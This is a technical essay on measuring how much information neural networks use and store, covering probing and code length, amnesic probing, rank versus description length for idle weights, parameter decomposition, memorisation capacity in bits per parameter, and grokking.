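Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the aim of probing. A network computes its representations from the sentence, and processing can't add information about a label. If different sentences also get different vectors, as they almost certainly do, no information is lost, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from its vectors. The representations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. We would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers measuring information should use the best probe available, however large, without penalising it for memorising.

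Their own experiments show why this isn't the most useful thing to measure. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify both the word and its context. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted no more information from BERT than from fastText, and usually slightly less, because they had too little data to extract all the information in the vectors.

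Code length measures how hard it is for a probe to extract the labels from a representation. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a probe without the key would need an enormous number of examples to learn to read it, so the labels would have a long code. Voita and Titov note that mutual information only limits how far the labels can be compressed. A layer can shorten the code by rearranging information that was already in the input. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a better goal for probing, but they do not try to define ease.

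### What the code length leaves out

The KL term in the variational code measures how much capacity the probe uses. It doesn't count the weights that produced the representation, and a short code doesn't imply that those weights contain much information.

ELMo with random upper layers is a counterexample. On the part-of-speech task, the online code was 462,000 bits long for layer 0 and 294,000 for the random layer 1. The random layer helps because it mixes in information from neighbouring words. But a few lines of code and a seed can reproduce its weights, so almost none of the improvement comes from information that training stored in them.

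A short code also doesn't show that the network relies on the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT relies on particular properties by deleting them from its final representations. The researchers trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from every vector, and repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing the most common label. Then they fed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

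| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

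Probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property. Six points are too few to rule out a relationship, and the phrase-boundary result alone is better evidence.

The same information can also be unused in one task and slightly useful in another. In this test, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When it had to guess a hidden word instead, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions.

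The large drops in the table are less reliable than they look. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly all the information they hold. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests. They found that for grammatical role and detailed part of speech, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property.

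They then tried LEACE, which makes the smallest change that prevents any linear probe from predicting the property. For grammatical role, this meant removing only 41 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% when 41 random directions were removed. So BERT does use grammatical role, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 7 points rather than 87.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects by transplanting activations from a model's run on one image into its run on another. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, but transplanting those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, transplanting them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about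 the count. A long code therefore does not prove that the network doesn't use a property.

### Recent uses

Researchers still use the online code mainly to compare representations. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to the sound features of letters in several languages, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to information about gender. Their scores are not directly comparable because the first paper divides the uniform code length by the online code length, and the second does the reverse. The 480-bit code in the worked example would score 2.08 in the first and 0.48 in the second.

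In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring use, because their labels describe what the model did. They gave five language models short documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as a text placing the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. The label recorded whether the model answered from the document or from memory. The probe's input was a set of importance scores for words in the document, calculated by four methods of explaining a model's answers. A short code meant the scores helped predict which source the model had used.

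When a single document contradicted the model's memory, deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect on the answer typically gave the best scores. By a related measure based on mutual information, this method removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source, while two widely used methods, based on gradients and on attention weights, removed about 9%.

A new method, MechLight, removed 16.5% of the uncertainty here and did best when there were two documents. It takes its scores from a single attention head, chosen according to which source the model used. The probe then has to predict that same label, so part of MechLight's success may come from the choice of head.

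These probes assess explanations without using activations. A short code shows that the scores vary with the model's choice of source, but this is only a correlation.

### Adding an intervention

An intervention can show whether the network relies on what a probe finds. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) designed such a test for Chronos-Bolt, a time series forecasting model, in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*.

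1. They feed the model pure sine waves and train online-code probes at five points in its decoder to predict which frequency band each wave belongs to.
2. They repeat this with random labels. The probe should not be able to compress these.
3. They use LEACE to remove the distinction between high and low frequencies from one layer after another. Each removal is fitted while the earlier ones are active, so that it catches whatever the earlier ones left.
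4. They let the altered model continue each wave and measure how far the main frequency of its forecast is from the true one.

Removing the property from several layers matters because networks often hold the same information in more than one place. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes identified with 100% accuracy which task a language model was performing, but transplanting activations at a single position never transferred the task to another run. Disturbing any single worked example in the prompt didn't disrupt the task either. Transfer required changing nearly all the positions together. Removing a property from one place may therefore do no harm simply because the network has a copy elsewhere.

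An intervention can also separate the parts of a representation that a probe uses from those that the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into many simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the network flipped the network's output much more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

Conversely, a probe can be trained on the results of interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position.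 All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls.

Together, the two methods could help to find unused capacity. If a layer's final step multiplies m activations by a matrix, and removing k directions from the result keeps the loss within tolerance, then k × m numbers in that matrix are unused on the tested data. But this spare capacity may have little to do with the probed property. Removing 36 random directions from BERT's vectors lowered word-prediction accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the vectors had spare capacity whether or not those directions held phrase boundaries. The test also counts directions, as rank does, and doesn't measure how many bits the network needs in the remaining directions.

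## Where rank and description length disagree about idle weights

Rank and description length can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. Hand-built layers are best for comparing the two measures because their builder knows what they contain.

### Three layers with known contents

Take three weight matrices, each 1,000 × 1,000.

The first layer's million weights are independent draws from a Gaussian prior, and the next layer multiplies its output by zero. The first layer's weight matrix has an effective rank of about 805 and a stable rank of about 250. None of its weights affects the network's predictions, so the posterior equals the prior, and the layer takes 0 bits under bits-back coding.

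The second matrix is a single column times a single row, and the network uses it. Its rank is 1 by every definition. A receiver needs 2,000 numbers to rebuild it, which take 16,000 bits at 8 bits each.

The third is a cyclic shift, which the network also uses. It copies each input to the output k places further along, wrapping around at the end. Each row and each column contains a single 1, so all 1,000 singular values equal 1, and the rank, effective rank and stable rank are all 1,000. But there are only 1,000 possible shifts, so specifying k takes about 10 bits.

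Effective rank is highest for the shift, lower for the idle layer and lowest for the rank-one layer. Description length is highest for the rank-one layer, much lower for the shift and zero for the idle layer.

Singular values describe only a small part of a matrix. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million degrees of freedom. Its singular values account for 1,000 of them, and the directions of its singular vectors account for the other 999,000. Every permutation matrix, which reorders its inputs, has the same singular values as the shift, but specifying an arbitrary permutation of 1,000 inputs takes about 8,530 bits.

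Description length doesn't automatically do better than rank. Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.032, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and noise in the weights may disturb each output by 10% of its typical size. Each weight can then vary by about a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, so describing it takes 2.6 bits. For a layer with the same total squared size as the shift, the weights' distance from zero adds another 0.7 million bits in total.

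| Layer | Effective rank | Stable rank | Bits-back with a Gaussian prior | Code that uses the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, output discarded | 805 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank one, in use | 1 | 1 | 3.3 million | 16,000 |
| Cyclic shift, in use | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 million | 10 |
| Arbitrary permutation, in use | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 million | 8,530 |

Bits-back coding separates the idle layer from the other three perfectly, but it gives those three the same length. The formula that Scherlis and Belrose derive for a Gaussian prior depends only on the ordinary volume of a network's neighbourhood and the neighbourhood's average distance from the centre of the prior, so patterns in the weights don't affect the length.

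Ordinary weight compression also does not exploit the shift structure. Storing one bit per weight takes a million bits, and a sparse code that records only the positions of the 1,000 nonzero entries takes about 11,400. Truncating the matrix's SVD saves nothing, because all the singular values are equal.

Recognising the idle layer requires checking behaviour. Encoding the shift in 10 bits also requires a short codeword for shifts, which sender and receiver must agree on before they see the weights. If "cyclic shift" were one of a million named patterns in their code, the name would take 20 bits and the whole message would take 30. No practical weight code has such a list, so the 10-bit figure shows only what is possible in principle.

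### Opposite trends during training

The same distinction explains why Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' QuBD estimate falls during training, while the description length Scherlis and Belrose derive from local volume rises.

Suppose a layer starts out random, with its output discarded, and training turns it into a cyclic shift that the network uses. Its effective rank rises from 805 to 1,000. Its description length rises from 0 to 3.3 million bits under Gaussian bits-back, but only from 0 to 10 bits under a code that has a codeword for shifts. QuBD's estimate starts near its maximum and falls almost to zero, because each bit-plane of the trained layer contains only two or three different 4 × 4 blocks.

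Random starting weights take many bits to write down, but a receiver who shares the prior can draw its own instead, provided it doesn't matter which random weights the network has. An untrained language model gives nearly every token a similar probability, so a model with newly drawn weights behaves much like the original. If the receiver had to reproduce the outputs of one particular random layer, as a student network does when it copies a random teacher, describing that layer would also take 3.3 million bits.

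The rising measure is better for measuring used capacity, since a network that has learned nothing should score close to zero. The falling measure can still detect real structure. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that QuBD's estimate followed the delayed improvement in grokking, where networks generalise long after they have memorised their training data. That is compatible with the steadily shrinking volume that Fan and colleagues saw on modular arithmetic, since the final weights can be highly patterned and still need to be precise, like those of the shift. Scherlis and Belrose expected description length to rise in general, with possible exceptions when a network consolidates its knowledge.

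### Truncating a learned algorithm

Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, tested whether large singular values contain what a network has learned. Xu trained transformers with 315,000 to 2.2 million parameters to calculate x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97. The three tasks shared every layer except the last. Mean accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 97% in all 15 combinations of three model sizes and five weight decay strengths.

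Xu then subtracted the starting weights from the final ones and replaced each matrix of changes in the shared layers with its best approximation of a given rank. The embeddings and output layers kept their trained values. At rank 50, the approximations retained about 88% of the squared size of the changes, but accuracy was no better than guessing. Recovering accuracy generally took a rank of 80 to 100 or more, in models whose vectors had 128 or 256 entries, although some set-ups were already well above guessing at rank 64.

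When truncated to rank 64, the smallest model got 67% of answers right if it had trained with the weakest weight decay and 3.5% with the strongest. Across all 15 set-ups, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%. The networks lost very different amounts of accuracy even though the entropy of their spectra was almost the same, which is good evidence that the spectrum alone doesn't predict what a network needs.

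Xu goes further and concludes that a learned algorithm takes up the full rank of every matrix, in patterns that no decomposition of the final weights can find. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the weight changes probably contain a large random part. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each training step multiplies the old weights by 0.999. By step 6,400, when the fastest of these models had learned all three tasks, less than 0.2% of the starting weights remained. The change in a matrix is then almost exactly the learned matrix minus the random starting matrix. An approximation of that change can't fully cancel the starting matrix, and the remainder acts as noise.

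The spectra fit this explanation. In the two smaller models, Xu needed on average about 51% of the components to reach 90% of the squared size, and about 80% to reach 99%. For a large square matrix of random Gaussian numbers, the figures are 51% and 77%. The noise could also explain the effect of weight decay, since stronger decay usually makes the final weights smaller, so the same leftover noise does more damage.

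Truncating the final weights themselves would settle the question. Rangamani did this in a recurrent network for modular addition and found that 12 components were enough in three of its four matrices. But that network had a different architecture and only one task, so the two results don't directly conflict.

A sender has the same choice of starting point. A receiver who has the seed can generate the starting weights without being sent them, but a message that describes how to cancel those weights may still be longer than one that describes the final weights from scratch. A good code would use the shorter message.

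Xu also found a set of directions that did work. They came from saved checkpoints and covered all the weights at once. Five of them restored 93% to 99% accuracy, and Xu calls the result a dramatically compact representation. But description length includes the directions as well as the five coefficients. Each direction has one number per weight, so storing five takes five times as much space as storing the change itself.

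A receiver with the same software could rebuild the weights from the training program, the settings and the random seeds. This description takes a few kilobytes, while the smallest model's weights take 630 kilobytes at 16 bits each. It can be this short because three formulas generate the training data, and the models trained on all of it at every step, so the order of the examples didn't matter.

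### A full memory with a random spectrum

Nobody knows how many bits the weights hold in Xu's models. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) studies a simpler case where the number can be calculated. A single d × d matrix has to store p facts, each pairing a random input vector with a random target vector, much as a fact might pair a city with its country. When the matrix multiplies an input, the result must match that input's target better than it matches any of the other p − 1 targets.

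For large d, the most facts that the matrix can store is given by

p ln p = d²/2.

Each fact specifies one of p targets, which takes log₂ p bits, so a full matrix stores about 0.72 bits per weight. At a width of 1,000, the formula gives about 46,500 facts, or 721,000 bits.

Giorlandino and colleagues also derived the distribution of a matrix's singular values at this limit, and their simulations agreed closely. The distribution is the same as for a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, so the full memory has an effective rank of about 805 and a stable rank of about 250, the same as the idle layer at the start of this section.

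The Hebbian rule, a cruder way to store facts, adds up one rank-one matrix for each fact and reaches only a quarter of the limit. A sum of so many random rank-one matrices also has nearly the same spectrum, so three layers of width 1,000 can hold 0, 180,000 and 721,000 bits with almost identical singular values.

Thamm and colleagues gave a similar warning with their random teacher, but here the difference can be quantified. Volume does distinguish the three layers. A random matrix gets any one fact right with probability 1/p. If the facts were independent, it would get all p of them right with probability 1/pᵖ, which corresponds to a description length of p log₂ p bits, equal to the information in the facts. Near the limit the typical volume is even smaller, because the constraints leave very few solutions.

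Rank limits how many facts a matrix can store, but a full-rank matrix may store none. Giorlandino and colleagues proved this limit for the simplified problem they analysed, where each input has its own set of competing targets. The 1/2 in the formula falls to about 0.31 at a quarter of the full rank and about 0.46 at half, so halving the rank lowers capacity by only about a tenth.

### Choosing components by their effect

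Singular vectors may be the wrong pieces to count. Xu also removed sets of ten directions from the weights. Each direction ran across all the matrices, and Xu used the gradients of a single task to choose each set by its effect on the output. Removing the set for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and on the other two tasks by less than one point.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, build a whole decomposition on this idea, which they call attribution-based parameter decomposition. They write all of a network's weights as a sum of C components. Each component can span several layers, and on any given input most of them should be removable without changing the output. The best set of components gives the shortest description of the ones that the network uses on each input:

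bits for an input = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank), summed over the components in use.

The first term gives the component's number in the list, and the second adds α bits for each unit of rank across the component's matrices. The components must also sum to the original weights.

The formula shows when two rank-one components should count as one. With C = 1,024, merging them saves 10 bits on every input that needs both, because one number then identifies the pair, but it wastes α bits on every input that needs only one. At α = 0 all the components merge into one, the original network, and when α is large enough every component has rank one.

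Rank and the number of components in use both change in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimise this sum. Braun and colleagues replaced rank with a penalty on the singular values of each component. They used gradients to estimate which components mattered most for each input, kept only the top k, and trained those to reproduce the original output.

In the first test, a small network compressed five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. Its 2 × 5 weight matrix has one column per feature, and when only one feature is present, only its column matters. An SVD can split this matrix into at most two components. The new method recovered all five columns. Their directions were almost exactly right (an average cosine similarity of 0.998), but they were only 89% of the correct length. The method also found 100 components in a network that computes 100 functions with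 50 units, and in one that spreads such functions over two layers.

The method has serious practical problems. Every component is as large as the network, so 100 components take 100 times the memory. The results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Gradients also don't reliably predict what happens when a component is removed. Some components picked up parts of a second function.

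### Random removals

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removes the need for k and for gradient estimates. Each component is a rank-one matrix within a single layer, and a layer can have more components than the rank of its matrix.

1. A small auxiliary network looks at an input and gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1. A component with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
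3. Training adjusts the components and the auxiliary network so that the output stays the same after these random reductions. A penalty pushes every g towards 0, and another loss keeps the sum of the components close to the original weights.

The random reductions rule out decompositions that work as lookup tables. Such a decomposition has a separate component for every training input, each giving the right output by itself, and one last component that makes the sum correct. By the formula above, its description would be very short because every input uses only one component, but it would not explain how the network works. It fails when the unneeded components must be harmless in any combination, because leaving some of them in disturbs the output.

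On the toy models, the new method was more accurate, recovering the columns' directions almost perfectly and their lengths to within about 3%. But the two methods gave different results for the network with 50 units and 100 functions. The older method had split the output matrix into about 100 components, while the new one found 50 rank-one pieces that were nearly always active together, effectively forming a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had originally been unsure which answer was right, so even this toy model had no settled answer to test against.

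Another test shows that these methods, like rank, have no short description for a simple rule that needs full rank. An identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, was inserted into the networks that compress features. The method split it into 2 pieces in the 2-dimensional network and 10 in the 10-dimensional one. Although the method chooses its pieces by their effect on the output, it still needs one for each unit of rank, so a cyclic shift of 1,000 inputs would need 1,000 rank-one pieces, which contain 2 million numbers in total.

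### Parameter decomposition in a language model

The largest test so far is on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embeddings. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's 24 weight matrices into components. Randomly reducing the supposedly unimportant components had left weaknesses when used alone, so they also used an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of these components to remove.

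They also changed the measure of simplicity, because rank was misleading. Two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs can add up to a matrix of rank one, so a penalty on rank doesn't favor separating them. They therefore made the penalty larger for components that the network uses more often. They argue that an error in a component does harm every time the network uses it, so frequently used components need more precise numbers. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a component that the network uses four times as often needs one extra bit per number.

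The method started with 38,912 component slots, and 9,972 components remained active. On average, the model used 205 of them at each position in the text. Because 38,912 was only the number of slots provided, the 26% that remained active doesn't measure how much of its capacity the model uses. A better comparison is between the 9,972 active components and the 18,432 pieces that an SVD of all 24 matrices would give.

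As a result, the weights in use at one position have a much shorter description than the whole model. Each component has 1,536 numbers if it is in an attention matrix or 3,840 if it is in a feed-forward matrix, so the 205 components in use at one position hold between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the weights outside the embeddings. All 9,972 components hold between 15 and 38 million numbers, which may be more than the 28 million weights they replace.

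The result suggests that many directions are idle. In the second layer, only 848 components remained active, although its six matrices have a combined rank of up to 4,608. More than 80% of that layer's directions are therefore unnecessary within the accuracy of the decomposition, but that accuracy is modest. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components with nonzero importance at each position, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

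The adversarial test also showed that many components that are idle when removed one at a time or in random groups matter in combinations chosen to do harm. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the predictions had diverged from the original by 0.83 nats. After 320 steps, they had diverged by 40 nats, which is total failure.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a complete pass on such a test would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused mechanisms each add an error of 0.01 to some quantity, half of them upwards and half downwards. The errors largely cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.3 or less. But an adversary who removes all the downward ones leaves 500 upward errors, which add up to 5. The mechanisms are idle in practice unless removals are chosen this way. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the count of idle directions depend on which removals the measurer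 allows, as well as on the loss tolerance.

They also acknowledge the deeper problem that a short list of the weights in use isn't a short description of the computation those weights perform. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is, so they use the penalties on rank and frequency as proxies.

Larger models make all this harder. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the random-removal method to small transformers. It also describes a competing approach that reconstructs gradients instead of weights and allows components of higher rank. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by decomposing only what a model uses on a chosen set of inputs. It points out that the largest language models are several orders of magnitude bigger than the four-layer model, and that no known answers exist at that scale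 to guide the work. According to *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), the adversarial method gives uninterpretable components in larger models, and editing them works poorly.

### Where rank is good enough

For the rank-one layer, rank gives the right answer immediately. One column and one row describe the layer, leaving only the precision of their entries to determine. Rangamani's modular-addition network is a realistic example.

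A small change also lets rank handle the idle layer. If there is no nonlinearity between a layer and the next one, the measurer can multiply the two matrices and take the rank of the product, which is 0 when the second matrix is zero. If there is a nonlinearity, the measurer can instead truncate the layer and check the loss, as Urdshals and colleagues did with Pythia. This is already a simple description-length method, because the number of components kept determines how many numbers the file must contain.

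Rank is a good place to start because it takes less work than a parameter decomposition, which requires a new training run with several loss terms to balance. To find out whether one layer of a trained network could be stored in less space, the obvious first step is to truncate it to a lower rank and measure the loss.

### An experiment with planted idle weights

A fair test would add known amounts of idle and used capacity to the same network and see which measures respond correctly.

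Idle weights are easy to plant between two matrices that the network multiplies directly, such as the value and output matrices of an attention head. The experimenter adds q random rows to the first matrix and q columns of zeros to the second, which leaves their product unchanged. The zeros would reveal the addition, so the experimenter then mixes the rows of the first matrix with a random rotation and undoes the rotation in the second. Every weight now appears to matter, but the network still computes the same function. If each row has n entries, the first matrix contains q × n idle directions.

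The experimenter could control how much capacity each network uses by training it to memorise a set of random strings containing a known number of bits, as Morris and colleagues did. Combining ten amounts of idle weights with ten amounts of memorised data would give 100 networks. Whoever measures the networks shouldn't know either amount for any of them.

A good measure would stay constant as the idle weights increase and rise by one bit for every bit the network has memorised. Rank isn't measured in bits, so a fair comparison would fit a conversion from rank to bits on half the networks and test it on the rest. If rank with a loss check predicted the memorised bits as well as the best code did, it would be the better choice because it is easier to compute. A second set of networks should contain shifts, which take 10 bits to describe, and arbitrary permutations, which take 8,530, to test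 whether any measure can distinguish them.

Effective rank computed from the first matrix alone will rise with q. Truncation by size will remove the useful directions first if the planted rows are large. Straight-line estimates of local volume will probably count the idle directions too, as they seem to have counted the unused input vectors in Pythia 31M. Random-walk estimates of the local learning coefficient should do better, because exactly flat directions add nothing to them.

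A small version of the test doesn't require planting idle weights, because the digit classifier that Scherlis and Belrose measured already has some, attached to the pixels that are blank in every test image. Its 4,810 parameters match a network with 64 pixels, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, so each blank pixel would account for 64 idle weights. Deleting those pixels can't change the classifier's predictions on the test images, so any change in its estimated description length beyond sampling noise must be estimator error.

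## Telling learned structure from memorised data

A good measure of used capacity must count the weights a network uses to store a memorised random string. So even an exact measurement of used capacity may not show whether the network has learned anything general.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* that MDL can in principle distinguish learned structure from memorised data. A lookup table reduces the code length of the data to zero, but the table is as long as the data, so the total stays the same. Only a model that has found a pattern makes the total shorter. For example, 2,554 answers to sums modulo 113 take about 17,400 bits as a plain list. If a network that gets them all right could be described in 5,000 bits, it could not be storing them one by one. But codes for real networks are rarely tight enough for this comparison.

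### Storage when there is nothing to generalise

Morris and colleagues used uniform random strings because the information in them is known exactly. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it without a model takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits each string takes to encode using the model's predictions. If a string now takes 104 bits, the model stores 600 bits about it. They added up these savings, repeated the training with larger datasets, and took the largest total as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits (about 35,700 complete strings), or 3.65 bits per parameter.

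The plateau near 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on what the architecture could hold, because gradient descent may miss the best weights. Reaching the plateau also takes a lot of training. One model memorised about 3.6 million bits on most datasets but only 1.98 million on a dataset of 8 million strings. It trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each, so it saw each of those 8 million strings only 256 times.

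Raising the models' precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight added little capacity, with each extra bit storing only about 0.02 bits of data. Capacity varied more with width and depth, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision.

Networks can learn something reusable even from random data. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, then replaced every string with a new one. Accuracy fell to chance at once, but the networks memorised the new strings after fewer presentations than the old ones. The largest one-layer model memorised some of them after a single presentation. Its attention heads had learned to pass on information that identifies a string, while the feed-forward layers stored the strings themselves. Restoring the old feed-forward weights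 while keeping the new attention weights raised accuracy on the old strings above chance. The attention weights had therefore learned a general skill, though it doesn't help predict a string the network has never seen.

### Unintended memorisation

On real text, a model can save bits by learning grammar as well as by storing passages. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model that stands in for the true source of the data. For a passage x, they calculate

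total = bits without a model − bits with the trained model,

unintended memorisation = max(0, log₂(p_trained(x) / p_reference(x))),

generalisation = total − unintended memorisation.

Suppose a passage takes 700 bits to encode without a model, 200 with the reference model and 150 with the trained model. The trained model saves 550 bits, of which 500 count as generalisation and 50 as unintended memorisation. If the passage took 230 bits with the trained model, all 470 bits saved would count as generalisation. With uniform random strings, the reference model saves nothing, so every bit the trained model saves counts as unintended memorisation.

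For text, Morris and colleagues trained models on deduplicated passages of 64 tokens and measured unintended memorisation against reference models. One reference was a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset. Another, which could be much larger, was the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation data. Measured against this second reference, unintended memorisation rose with the size of the training set and then fell. Test loss got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and improved rapidly once the information exceeded it. They suggest that a model that has reached its capacity has to share information between passages, which makes it generalise.

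They also tested whether the models could complete training passages from the first 32 tokens. When the training set was large, the models completed passages from outside it about as often as passages from within it. A model can therefore reproduce a training passage without having memorised it.

### Why the figures differ

Published capacities range from about 0.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, but they count different things.

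Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts instead of strings. They invented people with random birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers, and described each person in sentences that varied in wording and order. They found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses this test, puts the information at 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can therefore store the details of roughly 4 million people.

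Capacity for useful facts seen 100 times each also fell by a factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk. When a special token was placed before the useful text, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for the smallest one-layer model that could recall every fact in a random list. For lists of at least 1,560 facts, the researchers found a capacity of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. But they dispute the usual claim that capacity grows in proportion to size, because the number of parameters outside the embedding table grew much more slowly than the number of facts.

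The embedding table largely explains this. Every entity had its own row, so the table grew with the list. The longest list contained 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the model had only 4,617 parameters outside the table. To store the facts without the table, each of those parameters would have to hold about 152 bits. The embeddings must therefore store most of the information, and including them brings capacity back to close to 2 bits per parameter.

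*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports 0.785 bits for small transformers that read four random tokens and predict one random label. Each label carries only 6.8 bits, but to predict it the network has to distinguish its input from thousands of others. In a 64-token string, by contrast, recognising the opening helps to predict all the tokens that follow. Training also used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and both make exact storage harder.

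| Training data | What counts as stored | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 64-token strings | Every bit saved on any token | A million steps | 3.5–3.6 |
| Random facts, one token per entity | Lists recalled without error | Up to 40,000 exposures | 2.04–2.19 |
| Invented biographies | Facts, however worded | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Invented biographies | Facts, however worded | 100 exposures | 1 |
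| Random 100-bit strings | 100 bits per string predicted with 90% accuracy | About 40 exposures for the rarest strings | 0.5–1 |
| Random labels for four-token inputs | Bits saved on the label | Strong weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

The threshold in the fifth row, from the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, can also distort the count. Predicting a random bit with 90% accuracy saves only 0.53 bits, so a string that just meets the threshold may contain 53 bits of stored information instead of 100, while strings just below it add nothing to the count.

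Nobody has varied all these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But the effect of exposure is well established, because Allen-Zhu and Li varied it while keeping the task the same.

### The rise and fall of complexity

Grokking, where a network generalises long after memorising its training data, offers a chance to watch memory give way to structure. DeMoss and colleagues followed small transformers through this change on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. At each point in training, they looked for the shortest description they could find:

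1. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, if that takes fewer numbers.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Check that the loss has changed by less than the tolerance, usually 1.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, a general-purpose compression program.
5. Repeat with other ranks and grid spacings, using an automatic search, and keep the smallest file.

DeMoss and colleagues found that networks grew more complex while memorising the training examples and became simpler as they generalised. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the examples, stayed complex and never generalised. The researchers' compressor can discard random weights that don't affect the loss, which the QuBD estimate of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues can't do.

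Simpler measures did not capture the pattern. With bzip2 alone, random digits took up most of the space, so the files were 30 to 40 times larger and their size barely changed during training. Rounding without the low-rank step gave estimates about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay. The size of the weights is also a poor measure because it does not account for their trailing digits.

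DeMoss and colleagues then tried to make networks simpler during training by penalising spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank, which pushes the network towards using fewer directions. They combined this penalty with weight decay and added random noise to the weights to stop the network from relying on precise weight values. The resulting networks had the shortest total description of any they compared. DeMoss and colleagues credit this regulariser with causing grokking, but networks trained with weight decay alone also grokked, so the experiment doesn't show that the spectral penalty was responsible.

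Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested whether low rank drives generalisation. Their transformers all memorised the training data within 250 steps, but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen sums. The effective rank of one feed-forward matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after a model reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. The rank usually began to fall before the model reached 95%, but only after test accuracy had started to rise.

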